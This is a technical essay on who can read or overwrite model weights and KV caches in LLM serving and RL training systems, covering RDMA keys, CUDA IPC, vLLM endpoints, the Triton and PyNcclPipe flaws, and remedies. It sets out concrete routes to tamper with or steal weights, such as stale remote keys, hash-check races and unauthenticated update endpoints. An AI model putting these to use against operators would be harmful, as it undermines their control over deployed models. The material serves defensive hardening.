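- Do not overwrite a buffer that the worker is still reading. This matters in packed mode, where the trainer saves memory by sending the weights in chunks through a reusable buffer, which is 1 GiB by default.

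With several GPUs, one trainer process could refill its buffer while the worker on its GPU was still reading the previous chunk. vLLM prevents this with a barrier, a point where every trainer process waits for the others. At one byte per parameter, MiniMax's M2 would need at least 215 chunks, and the second rule applies to each.

vLLM's own trainer code follows both rules automatically. But vLLM also gives instructions for trainers that don't use its code, and whoever writes such a trainer has to follow the rules by hand, because CUDA enforces neither. A mistake could leave the worker with a mixture of values from different parts of the model. To catch this, the trainer could send a checksum with each chunk, and the worker could test it against its own copy rather than the shared buffer, which could still change.

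The way vLLM distributes handles also gives workers more access than they need. The trainer processes pool their handles, and one of them sends the merged collection, with an entry for each GPU. Each worker receives every entry but uses only the one for its own GPU. Sending each worker a separate list would restrict this access, and vLLM already accepts that format for updates in which workers need different parameters. The handles also travel as serialised Python objects, which creates a separate risk for the process that unpacks them.

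### ByteExpress and ownership inside one process

ByteExpress serves ByteDance's recommendation, search and advertising systems, where workers repeatedly fetch model parameters over RDMA from servers that each store part of the model. Some designs receive messages into a fixed ring of buffers, so an application must finish with each buffer, or copy its contents, before the ring reuses it. Huang and colleagues wanted applications to be able to keep received data for as long as a computation required.

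The software allocates a buffer when a message needs one, and the network card writes the data there. The communication layer then passes the buffer to an application thread without copying it. That thread can keep the buffer, hand it to another thread, or free it after processing. This requires an allocator that lets one thread free memory that another allocated, and ByteExpress gets that ability from the existing allocator rpmalloc.

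The communication layer transfers ownership of the buffer to the application but keeps its own access. All threads in a process share an address space, so the communication layer could still read or overwrite the buffer. The buffer also stays registered with the network card, so handing it to an application thread does not in itself revoke a remote sender's permission to write to it. ByteDance can accept this if it trusts the whole process, but the design would not protect weights from a compromised communication library.

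Flexible ownership takes extra memory. In tests with up to eight threads, ByteExpress's allocator and rpmalloc were the fastest of those compared, but they used up to about 50% more memory at peak than the others. In production, ByteExpress cut the average time to fetch parameters by 35.7% compared with ordinary TCP networking. That figure reflects the whole system, including the switch to RDMA, not the benefit of passing buffers without a copy alone.

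### Ownership between organisations

Within one company, an administrator can usually stop a process that doesn't release its weights, but a model provider can't do this on another company's machines.

Amazon Bedrock lets AWS customers use models from several providers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one Model Deployment Account per provider in each AWS Region (a group of data centres in one area) where the service is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the providers have no access to them. After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software into the accounts.

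AWS does not define "deep copy". In programming, it means duplicating everything the original refers to, instead of storing a reference to it. AWS's sentence mentions software but not the weights, though a deployment needs both. If the term has its programming meaning here and covers the weights, the provider could delete its original without affecting the copy on Bedrock.

Because the model provider can't enter the accounts, it can't see Bedrock's logs or the customers' prompts and answers. This protects the customers' data from the provider, but an AWS team runs the accounts, so the arrangement doesn't protect the provider's weights from AWS. What AWS may do with the weights depends on its agreement with the provider.

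The provider also has no technical way to take the model back. It can ask AWS to delete the copy, much as an FF-A owner asks a receiver to relinquish memory, but no relayer confirms the deletion. A model offered in ten Regions would be in at least ten accounts, and the provider would depend on AWS to delete it from all of them.

### Quantised copies and fine-tuned adapters

Serving systems also produce new weights from old ones. The process that computes the new weights owns the memory they are in, but this doesn't determine who should control them. A licence or contract may decide who legally owns them. For access control, it is more useful to ask what someone could do with the new weights alone, and whose secrets that person could recover from them.

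A quantised copy is a complete model. The conversion discards some precision, so a thief cannot recover the original weights exactly, but would rarely need to. The converter adds nothing secret except perhaps the choice of method. The model owner's restrictions should therefore apply in full to the copy, and the engineer or program that made it should gain no new rights.

Restrictions on a model don't automatically carry over to versions derived from it. Permissions on the original file have no effect on a new file, or on the converted weights in the GPU memory of SGLang's daemon. A tool that identifies the model by the original file's checksum would not recognise the quantised version. The system has to record which model each derived file came from and give that file at least as much protection as the original.

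An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises a model for some task. In the common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter then has r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k in W. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 98,304 numbers, roughly 1% of the about 9.4 million in W.

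The adapter doesn't contain the base weights W and can't be used to answer requests without them, but it may reveal something about its training data. If a customer supplied that data, the customer has the stronger claim to control the adapter, while the model owner keeps control of W. This division works as long as the adapter and W are in separate files, although an engine that uses both must be able to read both.

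The base weights W and the customer's adapter BA can't be protected separately if the operator adds them together in advance and stores only the merged weights W′. Anyone with W′ and the adapter can subtract BA to recover W, apart from rounding errors, and anyone with W′ and W can recover BA the same way. Reading the merged weights should therefore require permission from both the provider and the customer. A provider that gave the customer a merged file would also be giving away its base model.

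Bedrock lets customers use a fine-tuned model that AWS stores. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* calls this model the customer's custom model and describes it as a fine-tuned version of a Bedrock model, "managed and stored by AWS". The customer can have the right to use the model and pass it on without receiving the weights as a file.

By default, a custom model on AWS is available only in the account and Region where the customer created it. The customer can share it only with an account in the same AWS organisation, and must set permissions for the account and the model (AWS, *Share a model for another account to use*). The recipient then makes a copy. If the original is encrypted with a key that the customer manages, the customer must also allow the recipient's role to decrypt it (AWS, *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models*).

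AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* explains that whoever copies a model can encrypt the copy with a different key. If the recipient chooses its own key, the copy stays readable even if the first customer later withdraws access to the original's key.

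## Ending the sender's access

A trainer that has finished sending new weights to an inference worker can still have five forms of access, and removing one leaves the others in place.

| What the sender still has | What it allows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A mapping | Reading, and usually writing, the same memory on the same machine | Unmapping the memory or stopping the process |
| A handle | Mapping the memory again after unmapping it | Closing every copy of the handle, or freeing the memory |
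| A remote key | Reading or writing the memory from another machine, within the limits set at registration | Deregistering the memory or invalidating the key |
| A storage credential | Fetching the weight file again, or replacing it | The storage service, by rejecting the credential |
| A decryption key | Decrypting any copy of the encrypted file | Nothing, for files already encrypted with that key |

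Stopping the trainer's process removes its mappings. But anyone who has copied the trainer's storage credential can still replace the weight file, and the worker will load the replacement the next time it restarts.

Remote keys are easy to overlook because a peer can use one without running a program on the receiver's machine, so nothing unusual appears in that machine's process list.

### How RDMA grants and withdraws access

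Setting up RDMA involves the operating system, but the transfers bypass it, as Licker and colleagues explain. The operating system can therefore refuse to register memory, but it has no opportunity to refuse an individual write. Some details of the procedure matter for access control:

- At registration, the receiver sets the region's start, its length and the remote operations it allows (reads, writes or both). The operating system pins the pages, which keeps them at fixed physical addresses.
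- The receiver passes the address and the remote key to the sender in an ordinary message. For each write, the receiver's card compares them with its record of the region.
- If the sender wants to announce a write, it attaches a 32-bit number called an immediate value, which the receiver's card reports to the software there. A plain write produces no report.

The receiver can end this access in several ways:

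- Deregistration deletes the card's record of the region, so the key stops working for every peer that has it. To use the region again, the receiver has to register it again and distribute a new key.
- A memory window is a separate grant over part of a registered region, with its own key and its own rights. The receiver can invalidate the window and leave the region registered. One kind, called type 2, can also be limited to a single connection, which makes its key useless on any other.
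- With remote invalidation, the sender's last message instructs the receiver's card to invalidate the key.
- Closing the connection blocks everything that would arrive through it, but the key for a whole region may still work through another connection.

*RFC 5042* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007) sets security rules for RDMA over ordinary internet protocols. They don't apply to InfiniBand or Amazon's network cards, which follow other specifications, but the risks to memory are much the same.

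The main rule for written data is that the receiver should revoke remote access after the transfer finishes and before it checks or uses the data. A receiver that relies on remote invalidation has to confirm that the sender carried it out, and revoke the access itself if the sender did not. After access is revoked, the network card must guarantee that packets carrying the old key can no longer change the buffer.

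Several other rules limit what a key allows in the first place:

- If the receiver wants a peer only to write, it must not also allow reads. A decode worker that allowed both could let a prefill worker read the KV caches of other users.
- The key should cover only the data for this transfer, because a peer can access anything within the region's bounds.
- Peers that don't trust each other must not get write access to the same buffer through different keys. Revoking one of those keys would also leave the other working.
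- Such peers must not share a key that is valid on several connections either, since any of them could invalidate it early and cut off the rest.
- The receiver should clear old data from a buffer before it allows remote reads.

### ReDMArk and the weakness of remote keys

A remote key protects memory only if outsiders can't obtain or guess it. Slides from a 2019 USENIX workshop list predictable keys among the vulnerabilities of one-sided RDMA. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues criticised RDMA for relying on access tokens included in every message, since an eavesdropper on the network can easily obtain sensitive information and modify passing packets. They proposed sRDMA, in which the network cards authenticate and encrypt the traffic.

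*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) then examined the security of InfiniBand-based systems more broadly and found the existing mechanisms insufficient against attackers in the network and on the connected machines. The attacks included unauthorised memory access, packets injected under another machine's identity, and denial of service. According to slides published by the OpenFabrics Alliance, the study covers ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations. The underlying problem was that a card could accept a request containing the right numbers without any proof of who had sent it.

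Some of these problems have fixes, but the operator has to turn them on. IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates network packets, stops an eavesdropper from reading keys or forging requests. A timeline in the OpenFabrics slides lists IPsec for RoCE, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, under August 2020. Pinkerton and Deleganes had already required IPsec support for their family of protocols in 2007. They advised against TLS because it would have forced the network card to hold back packets that arrived out of order. They also warned that IPsec has to cover the whole path between the two machines, since any computer on an unprotected stretch can attack the traffic.

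If a key leaks to a different peer, a memory window limited to one connection stops that peer from using it. The card and its firmware have to prevent predictable keys. Under the 2007 rules, keys were already supposed to be hard to predict and reused by the card as slowly as possible, but this evidently didn't solve the problem.

Attacks from the same machine are harder to rule out. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an unprivileged user could inject packets into RDMA connections created on the local network card. An operator should therefore test the installed cards and firmware before running an untrusted job on the same server as an inference worker.

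None of these fixes stops a peer that received its key legitimately from using it after the transfer. In a serving system, that peer is usually a trainer or a prefill worker.

### fabric-lib's weight updates

In fabric-lib, Perplexity AI's transfer library, registering a region produces a descriptor for the owner to send to its peers. The descriptor contains the region's address and a remote key for each network card that serves the GPU.

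At the start of a training run, a controller program collects the descriptors of the inference workers' memory. It computes a schedule of which training GPU will send which parameter to which inference GPU, and gives it to all the training GPUs. After each training step, the controller signals them to start writing. In the published pseudocode, it waits for every training worker to finish before the inference workers generate again.

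Updating a trillion-parameter model this way takes 1.2 to 1.3 seconds. A detailed profile of one training process, for the model Kimi K2, shows how 1,233 milliseconds were spent:

| Work | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Reassembling parameters that the trainer had split across GPUs | 518 |
| Waiting for other training processes | 357 |
| Copying weights from main memory to the GPU | 184 |
| Converting weights to lower precision | 88 |
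| Submitting 1,144 RDMA operations | 26 |
| Merging related parameters | 18 |
| Everything else, including transfer time that the other work didn't hide | 42 |

The network transfer runs in parallel with the other work and adds at most 42 milliseconds. Preparing the weights and waiting for other processes take up most of the update, so a few milliseconds of access control would hardly lengthen it.

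An inference worker takes no part in the transfer, so it can't detect when an update begins or ends and can't revoke access at the right time. The schedule reuses the same memory descriptors for every update, so unless the keys are withdrawn between updates, a training GPU can overwrite live weights at any moment, even while the worker is answering a request. The controller can detect when an update ends, so it could signal the workers to allow access just before each update and revoke it afterwards.

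### fabric-lib's cancellation rule for KV pages

A decode worker stores the KV cache in fixed-size blocks called pages, which it reuses for later requests. If it reused a page while an old write was still on its way, one user's data could overwrite another's. Licker and colleagues prevent this as follows:

1. To cancel a request, the decode worker tells the prefill worker and keeps the request's pages reserved.
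2. The prefill worker uses a cancellation token for that request to stop any new transfers.
3. The prefill worker waits until all the writes it has already submitted are finished, and then sends a confirmation.
4. Once the decode worker has the confirmation, it can give the pages to another request.

The prefill worker has to block new transfers before it waits for the old ones to finish. Otherwise, a transfer could begin between the end of the wait and the block.

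A crashed prefill worker can't send a confirmation, so the two workers exchange heartbeats, regular messages that show the connection is working. If the prefill worker stops responding, the decode worker cancels the request after a timeout, on the grounds that writes can no longer reach it.

This protects against ordinary faults, but a write might still arrive after the heartbeats stop if only the program that sends them has hung, or if a broken network link recovers after the timeout. Invalidating the key before reusing the pages would block such writes. Closing the connection would also help on hardware that has connections, but the protocol Amazon's cards use has none.

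The rule doesn't protect against a malicious prefill worker, because the decode worker has to trust the prefill worker's confirmation. The procedure that Licker and colleagues describe doesn't invalidate the key, so the prefill worker could confirm and then write anyway.

A malicious prefill worker might not need to wait for a cancellation. Each request comes with a descriptor of the decode worker's KV memory and a list of the page numbers where the prefill worker should write. But the network card checks only whether a write falls inside the registered region. If the descriptor covers the entire pool of pages, the prefill worker can write to the pages of any user whose cache is in that pool.

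The counter that the decode worker uses to decide when to start doesn't end the sender's access either. In the simplified pseudocode, the worker expects one write per page and layer, plus one for the extra context. A prompt of 4,096 tokens with 128 tokens per page would need 32 × 94 + 1 = 3,009 writes in a model with 94 layers. A count of 3,009 shows that the expected number of announced writes has arrived, but it doesn't prevent another write, and a plain, unannounced write wouldn't change the count.

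To enforce the rule, the decode worker could create memory windows for each request and invalidate them before reusing the pages. But a window covers a continuous range of addresses, and this prompt's cache could be scattered over 3,008 places. It would be simpler to give each prefill worker its own small receiving buffer and have the decode worker copy the data into its pages. There is probably time for the extra copy, because in a test with a 128,000-token prompt, the prefill worker spent about 35 milliseconds computing each layer and 1.6 milliseconds transferring it.

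### WeightBridge and Ray Direct Transport

Two other systems put buffers between the trainer and the live weights, mainly to save memory and handle different weight formats. The buffers also change what the trainer can do after an update.

*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from Meta and Harvard in which the trainers still start the writes. The library divides the model into chunks of roughly equal size and sends one per round. On the receiver, a GPU program collects the pieces from different senders, converts them to the format the worker needs and writes them into the model. The buffers have to be small because a trillion-parameter model uses more than 60 GB of each 80 GB GPU and leaves less than 5 GB for RDMA.

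In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues have the workers read the weights from the trainer instead. Ray is a framework that coordinates programs across machines, and RDT is its method for passing data directly between GPUs. Both sides register their buffers once, at startup. The trainer gathers one block of the model at a time and packs the slices that a worker requests into its own buffer. The worker reads them by RDMA, copies them out of its receiving buffer, processes them and installs them in the live model. After its last slice of a block, the worker sends the trainer a release signal. The trainer discards the block once all the workers have sent this signal.

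| | fabric-lib | WeightBridge | RDT in vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer | Trainer, by writing | Trainer, by writing | Inference worker, by reading |
| Where the data arrives | In the live weights | In small buffers that later rounds reuse | In a buffer that the worker registered |
| Who installs the weights | Trainer | Inference worker | Inference worker |
| Risk if the keys keep working | Trainer changes live weights | A peer changes a chunk before the worker installs it | Worker reads whatever the trainer puts in its buffer next |

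With WeightBridge, a late write can corrupt the chunk in the buffer but not weights that the worker has already installed. The inference workers also pass pieces to one another by RDMA to avoid sending the same data twice, so a late write could come from another worker as well as from a trainer.

RDT's design needs no remote write access to the worker's memory, at least on InfiniBand, where a machine can read from a peer without giving that peer a key. An operator should still check which rights the software requests when it registers the worker's buffer. The design exposes the trainer's memory instead, because a worker that keeps its read access could fetch data the trainer later packs for another recipient. The trainer should therefore allow reads only during a transfer.

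The release signal corresponds to fabric-lib's confirmation. A worker that sends it too early mostly harms itself, because it may lose weights it still needs, but one that never sends it can hold up the update. Hao and colleagues tested a milder case by shutting down inference engines at two points during a training run. The trainers continued with the remaining engines, and the restarted engines rejoined at a later update.

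RDT took 7.53 seconds to update Kimi K2, roughly six seconds longer than fabric-lib took with as many training and inference GPUs. RDT sent two bytes per parameter where fabric-lib sent one, and vLLM's memory limits forced RDT to send the trainer's pipeline stages (groups of layers on separate GPUs) one after another. The extra time therefore can't be attributed to safer buffers alone. Hao and colleagues estimate that sending the stages in sequence is enough to make the update take at least about 5 seconds on their hardware.

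### When the sender changes a tensor after the check

Suppose an inference worker receives a 3,072 by 3,072 tensor at two bytes per value, or 18.9 MB. The worker has an approved hash for it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The trainer's remote key still works, so the trainer could rewrite the whole tensor in about 0.4 milliseconds over a 400 Gbit/s network card.

| Time | Trainer | Inference worker | Tensor in memory |
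|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Finishes writing and reports completion | Waits | Approved |
| 1 ms | Does nothing | Starts computing the hash | Approved |
| 2 ms | Does nothing | Finds that the hash matches and records the tensor as verified | Approved |
| 3 ms | Writes different values to the same address | Prepares to use the tensor | Altered |
| 4 ms | Does nothing | Computes an answer with the tensor | Altered |

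The worker computed the hash correctly, but its record is wrong because the trainer changed the weights afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Neither a stronger hash nor a signature on the model would help. Checking again later would catch a lasting change, but the trainer could have restored the original values by then.

With a full set of weights, the trainer could exploit the flaw before the check finishes, by changing the beginning of the data while the worker is still hashing the end. Hashing 60 GB takes 0.6 seconds at an assumed 100 GB per second.

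The argument for revoking access before verification is as follows:

1. A hash describes the bytes that the worker read while computing it.
2. If the sender can still write, those bytes can change after the worker has read them.
3. The worker may therefore use different bytes from the ones it checked.
4. Revoking every sender's write access, and letting pending writes finish or fail, rules out such changes.
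5. So the worker should revoke access first, then verify the weights, then use them.

Premise 4 has to hold for every sender with write access. In fabric-lib, an inference GPU can receive parameters from many training GPUs, and one overlooked key is enough to invalidate the check. The worker also has to keep access closed while it uses the weights, which in practice means until the next update.

The sender must not be able to change the bytes that the worker verifies and uses. Ending the sender's access to the buffer is one way to ensure this. The worker can also copy the data into private memory, then verify and use the copy, which leaves the sender's access to the original buffer in place.

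#### The objection from cost

Registering memory takes time, and a reinforcement learning system may update its weights after every training step. Jiang and colleagues list memory registration among the overheads that slow weight transfers in Miles, the training framework they compared with WeightBridge. RDT avoids repeated registration for this reason. Revoking access after every update seems to bring that delay back.

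This is a good reason not to deregister and re-register all the live weights each time. A memory window avoids most of that work because the region stays registered and its pages stay pinned. The worker then has to send a new key before each update, but that message is short compared with a trillion parameters.

A buffer with a private copy can also add little time. In WeightBridge, the GPU programs that pack and install the weights account for less than 3% of the total transfer time, and they run while the network is busy with other chunks. Hashing may take longer than either remedy. At the speed assumed above, it would add about 0.6 seconds to fabric-lib's 1.2-second transfer unless the two ran in parallel.

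#### The objection from trust in the sender

The trainer produces the weights, so a malicious trainer could send bad ones from the start, and if it also supplies the hash, they will pass the hash check. On this view, revoking its access afterwards accomplishes nothing.

This objection is largely right for a trainer that sends new weights every few seconds to workers in the same experiment. Nobody has evaluated those weights independently, so the hash mainly detects transmission errors. The objection fails when someone other than the sender approved the weights. For example, a company may test a model for weeks before releasing it, then copy the weights to new workers from the memory of running ones. A running worker had no part in that approval and shouldn't be able to change what a new worker loads.

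The sender can also become untrustworthy after the transfer. An intruder who takes over the trainer an hour later gets every key that still works, and could alter weights sent before the intrusion. Bugs are another reason to end access. Pinkerton and Deleganes point out that a faulty peer can modify a buffer too late without any bad intent.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Can the sender still change the checked data? | Can the sender still read it? | Where it works |
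|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy | No | Not the copy | Main memory and GPU memory |
| Invalidated key | Not through that key | Not through that key | Memory registered for RDMA |
| Sealed memory | No | Yes | Main memory on one Linux machine |
| Lease | Until it expires | Until it expires | Wherever something enforces the expiry |

#### Private copies

The receiver has to copy the data first and then verify the copy. If it hashes the shared buffer and copies afterwards, the sender can change the data in between.

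Since a GPU rarely has room for two complete sets of weights, the worker has to verify and install new weights in chunks. If the seventh chunk fails the check, the live model already contains six new chunks alongside the remaining old weights. The worker should stop answering requests until it has a complete, verified set.

Main memory usually has more room, so the worker could verify the whole update there before installing any of it. WeightBridge can hold incoming weights in main memory, although Jiang and colleagues added this option to let the worker keep generating during a transfer. In their test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the option raised average GPU idle time per update from 137.5 to 403.4 milliseconds.

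The hash also has to match the data in the form in which it arrives. In RDT, each worker receives only its slices of the model. In fabric-lib, the trainer merges and quantises the weights before sending them. A hash of the original file won't match the received data in either case, so a trusted party has to compute hashes of the individual slices or the converted weights.

#### Invalidated keys

Invalidating a key needs no extra memory and no cooperation from the sender, so it suits systems that write straight into live weights. The receiver must wait for its network card to confirm the invalidation before it starts hashing the weights. It must also keep a list of every key that covers the memory, including keys for larger regions that overlap it. A memory window gives no protection if the sender also has the key to the whole region underneath.

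#### Sealed memory

Linux programs can create a memfd, an in-memory file that several processes can map. A process can place seals on the file, which permanently restrict what anyone can do with it. The write seal prevents all further changes to the contents, even by the process that created the file. Another seal prevents anyone from shortening the file, because doing so could crash a receiver that is reading it.

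Linux refuses to add the write seal while any process still has a shared, writable mapping of the file, so the sender must give up its write access first. The receiver can check the seals itself before it verifies the weights. Sealed files are much like the immutable buffers of Druschel and Peterson, except that the receiver doesn't have to check with the sender that the data can no longer change.

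A similar seal, called "future write", prevents only new writable access. Existing mappings keep working, so a receiver that accepts this seal instead of the ordinary write seal gives the sender the opportunity shown in the timeline.

Seals suit a loader that passes weights to several processes through main memory. They don't cover ordinary GPU allocations, so they don't protect weights that a process copies to the GPU and shares through CUDA IPC.

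#### Leases

A lease grants access until a fixed time. Since it ends without the holder's cooperation, a sender that crashes can't tie up memory indefinitely, as an unresponsive receiver can under FF-A. Standard RDMA keys don't expire, so the receiver's software has to enforce the deadline by invalidating the key. fabric-lib's timeout works like a lease without this enforcement, because the decode worker assumes that access has ended but doesn't revoke it.

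The receiver also can't verify anything in shared memory until the lease ends. With a five-second lease and an update that takes 1.2 seconds, it would wait 3.8 seconds needlessly. It is better to invalidate the key as soon as the transfer finishes and keep the lease for cases when the sender never reports that it has finished.

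## Who may take part in a transfer

Revoking a trainer's access after an update does little good if another program on the network can impersonate the trainer before the next update. A component that receives a request to send or accept data must therefore verify the requester's identity (authentication) and check that the requester is allowed to do what it asks (authorisation). For example, a cache store may be able to prove its identity but have no valid reason to send weights to a decode worker.

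Many systems skip both checks and treat possession of a name, number or token as permission. Remote keys work this way. Suppose a loader asks the model store for a weight file:

| Check | What the model store learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The request comes from loader 7 | Loader 7 may have no right to this model |
| Authorisation | Loader 7 may read this model | An intruder may control loader 7 |
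| Possession of a token | The requester has a valid token | The requester may have stolen it |

A model store can reasonably accept a token if outsiders can't guess it, it covers one object and one kind of access, and it expires soon. But if the token is written to a log, the store can't distinguish the loader from anyone who has read the log.

### The confused deputy

A component can use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that did this, which he called a confused deputy. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

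The compiler could check, for each file name, whether the user may write there. Alternatively, the user could open the file and pass the open file to the compiler. The operating system would check the user's rights when the user opens the file, and the compiler would not need rights of its own to it. Passing the open file is safer because no programmer has to remember to add a check.

Many components of a serving system could act as deputies, meaning that they use their own access rights on behalf of others. For example, a loader may be able to read every model in the store, and a cache store holds the caches of many users.

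#### The Triton flaw

NVIDIA's Triton is an open-source inference server. Its Python backend has a part written in C++ and a separate process that runs the model, and they pass data to each other through a named region of shared memory. Clients can also register their own shared memory by name, so that Triton reads inputs and writes outputs there instead of exchanging them over the network.

In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the security company Wiz describes how Triton didn't check whether a memory region's name belonged to a client's region or to the backend's internal one. The internal name has a long random part that nobody would guess, but an error message revealed the full name to clients. A client could then have Triton read and write the backend's private memory. Wiz concluded that a remote attacker without credentials could potentially take over the server, steal its models and change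 its answers. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August, in version 25.07 of the server and the Python backend.

Triton was a confused deputy, because it could open the internal region and the client could not. Removing the region's name from the error message would hide the region again but would not add the missing authorisation check. A server can add this check by keeping a list of the regions each client may use and rejecting any other name. FF-A's relayer makes a similar check when a receiver presents a handle.

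### Traffic between vLLM's machines

In vLLM, traffic between machines has no such checks by default. *Security*, the project's current guide for operators, describes all communication between machines as insecure unless the operator protects it. This includes KV cache transfers and the traffic among GPUs that run one model together. The guide tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

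Much of this traffic depends on PyTorch's distributed features. According to vLLM's summary of PyTorch's security guidance, these features are for internal use only. They send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and have no authorisation protocol, the last "for performance reasons".

PyTorch also makes the isolation harder. Processes that will work together find each other through its TCPStore, a small server for shared settings. By default, TCPStore listens on every network interface, including any that faces the internet. According to vLLM, the PyTorch team intends this behavior, which can affect single-machine deployments too. The operator has to set up a firewall that exposes only the API port to outsiders and limits access to the internal ports to trusted machines.

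### Joining an NCCL group

NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication among GPUs. In an NCCL broadcast, one member of a group sends data and all the others receive it. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, describe how a trainer uses this to update inference workers on other GPUs:

1. An initialisation call gives the workers the address and port where the group meets, the size of the group, and the number at which to start counting the workers. The trainer joins with the same address, port and size. This happens once, before training begins.
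2. A start call prepares the workers for an update.
3. An update call lists the names, shapes and number formats of the parameters, while the trainer broadcasts their values. The trainer can repeat this step to send the model in parts.
4. A finish call runs any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to lower precision.

With 16 inference workers, the broadcast group has 17 members, with the trainer's main process numbered 0 and the workers numbered 1 to 16. Every member receives every broadcast, so admitting a process to the group in effect gives it permission to read the weights. A compromised worker can therefore collect the whole model, even if its own GPU keeps only a sixteenth of it. In the RDT design, by contrast, each worker requests only the slices it needs.

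To join, a process needs an address, a port and a number, none of which proves anything about the process itself. The fixed size of the group offers a little protection, because a seventeenth worker can't simply be added to a group of sixteen, and a process that took a real worker's number would probably disrupt the start of training. This protection is a side effect, so an operator shouldn't rely on it. A controller could authenticate each worker before giving it the joining details, and a firewall could keep other machines away from the meeting point.

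The workers join the group only once, so the system doesn't recheck their membership before each update. If the operator discovers at step 40 that an intruder controls worker 9, that worker will keep receiving new weights until the operator stops it or builds a new group without it.

#### Who can start an update

The calls that control an update can go over HTTP to the same server that answers users' prompts. An operator can give that server an API key, a secret that clients send with their requests, but vLLM requires it only for URL paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`.

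| Endpoint | What it does | Does it require the API key? |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Answers a prompt | Yes |
| `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Loads an adapter, if the operator has enabled this | Yes |
| `/invocations` | Also runs the model on a prompt | No |
| `/pause` | Stops generation | No |
| `/init_weight_transfer_engine` | Sets up the connection to a trainer | No |
| `/update_weights` | Replaces model weights | No |
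| `/collective_rpc` | Runs arbitrary methods on the engine, in development mode only | No |

A client thus needs a key to load a small adapter but not to replace the model's weights. Whoever can make the initialisation call also decides which trainer supplies those weights, because the call contains the address where the group's members connect. The server again acts as a deputy, using its right to change the model on behalf of anyone who can reach the endpoint.

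vLLM's documents disagree on when these endpoints exist. Hao and colleagues write that the HTTP endpoints for weight transfer require a setting called `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE`. The security guide does not list them among the endpoints that depend on it. If Hao and colleagues are right, an operator has to turn on development mode to update weights over HTTP, which also turns on `/collective_rpc`. The guide says never to do this in production. It is also inconsistent about `/inference/v1/generate`, which appears once as protected by the key and once as a way around it. An operator should send a request without a key to each endpoint of the installed version and see what happens.

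vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that passes on only the requests on an approved list. Users' requests could go through a proxy that blocks every update endpoint, and the trainer's through another that first authenticates the trainer.

### Messages that can run code

A process that receives an IPC handle over HTTP has to turn the message back into Python objects. vLLM does this with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects as bytes. A pickle can contain instructions that call functions when Python unpacks it, so whoever writes the message may be able to run code in the process that reads it.

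vLLM needs more than the handle itself to use the memory. PyTorch also requires information such as the tensor's type and layout, some of it as Python objects that JSON, the usual text format for HTTP requests, cannot represent directly. vLLM's trainer code therefore pickles the whole collection, encodes it as text and places it in the request. The receiving code rejects it unless the operator has set `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION=1`.

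This setting records that the operator accepts the risk. It doesn't authenticate the sender or inspect the message. Once the setting is on, anyone who can reach the update endpoint may be able to run code in the worker, so the operator has to restrict that endpoint to the trainer. Another route in the code passes handles through Ray without this setting. Ray also relies on pickle, so that route is only as safe as the Ray cluster.

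A safer format would hold the handle as plain bytes, the shape as numbers and the type as a name from a fixed list. The receiver would check each field before building the object itself. vLLM already sends shapes and number formats as plain data alongside the pickled handles, so the change seems feasible. It would stop messages from running code, but the receiver would still need to authorise the sender, since a well-formed message can deliver bad weights.

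vLLM makes a similar assumption about its cache directories, which hold compiled programs and other files that speed up later starts. It loads these files without verifying their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code. The repair is to let only the account that runs vLLM write there.

#### The PyNcclPipe flaw

PyNcclPipe was one of vLLM's ways of moving a KV cache between machines. It sent the cache from GPU to GPU and sent control messages separately between CPUs. vLLM's developers intended the service to be reachable only at a private network address that the operator specified.

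However, vLLM used that address only for outgoing connections, and PyTorch's TCPStore listened on all interfaces regardless. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), an outsider who could reach the service could run code on the machine, because the service deserialised messages without checking who had sent them. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only deployments that used PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older V0 engine.

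In version 0.8.5, vLLM made the store listen only on the private interface. The OSV entry lists no change to how the service unpacks messages. The fix restored the isolation the developers had intended but did not add authentication, so another machine on the private network could still be a threat.

### Is an isolated network enough?

The case for relying on the network goes roughly as follows:

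1. Only machines on the isolated network can reach the internal ports.
2. Every program on those machines may do anything that the internal ports allow.
3. Both of these remain true while the system is running.
4. So every request that arrives comes from a program entitled to make it.
5. So further checks would slow down the system without preventing anything.

Premise 1 can fail through an unnoticed default, as PyNcclPipe shows, but it can also fail without an open port. vLLM can fetch images and other media from web addresses that users supply. If a user supplies an address inside the private network, the request comes from the vLLM server, which the firewall trusts. This is another confused deputy, and vLLM addresses it with a list of permitted domains and a setting that blocks redirects to other addresses. The optional tool that runs code written by the model has the same weakness, because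 its container may be able to reach the host's network by default.

In most systems that separate prefill, decode, caching and training, the components need different rights. A cache store has no reason to call `/update_weights`, but without authorisation checks it can do so just as the trainer can. Network isolation blocks outside machines but gives every machine inside the same rights. An operator can add firewall rules for each pair of machines, though these can't distinguish between two programs on the same machine that connect to the same port.

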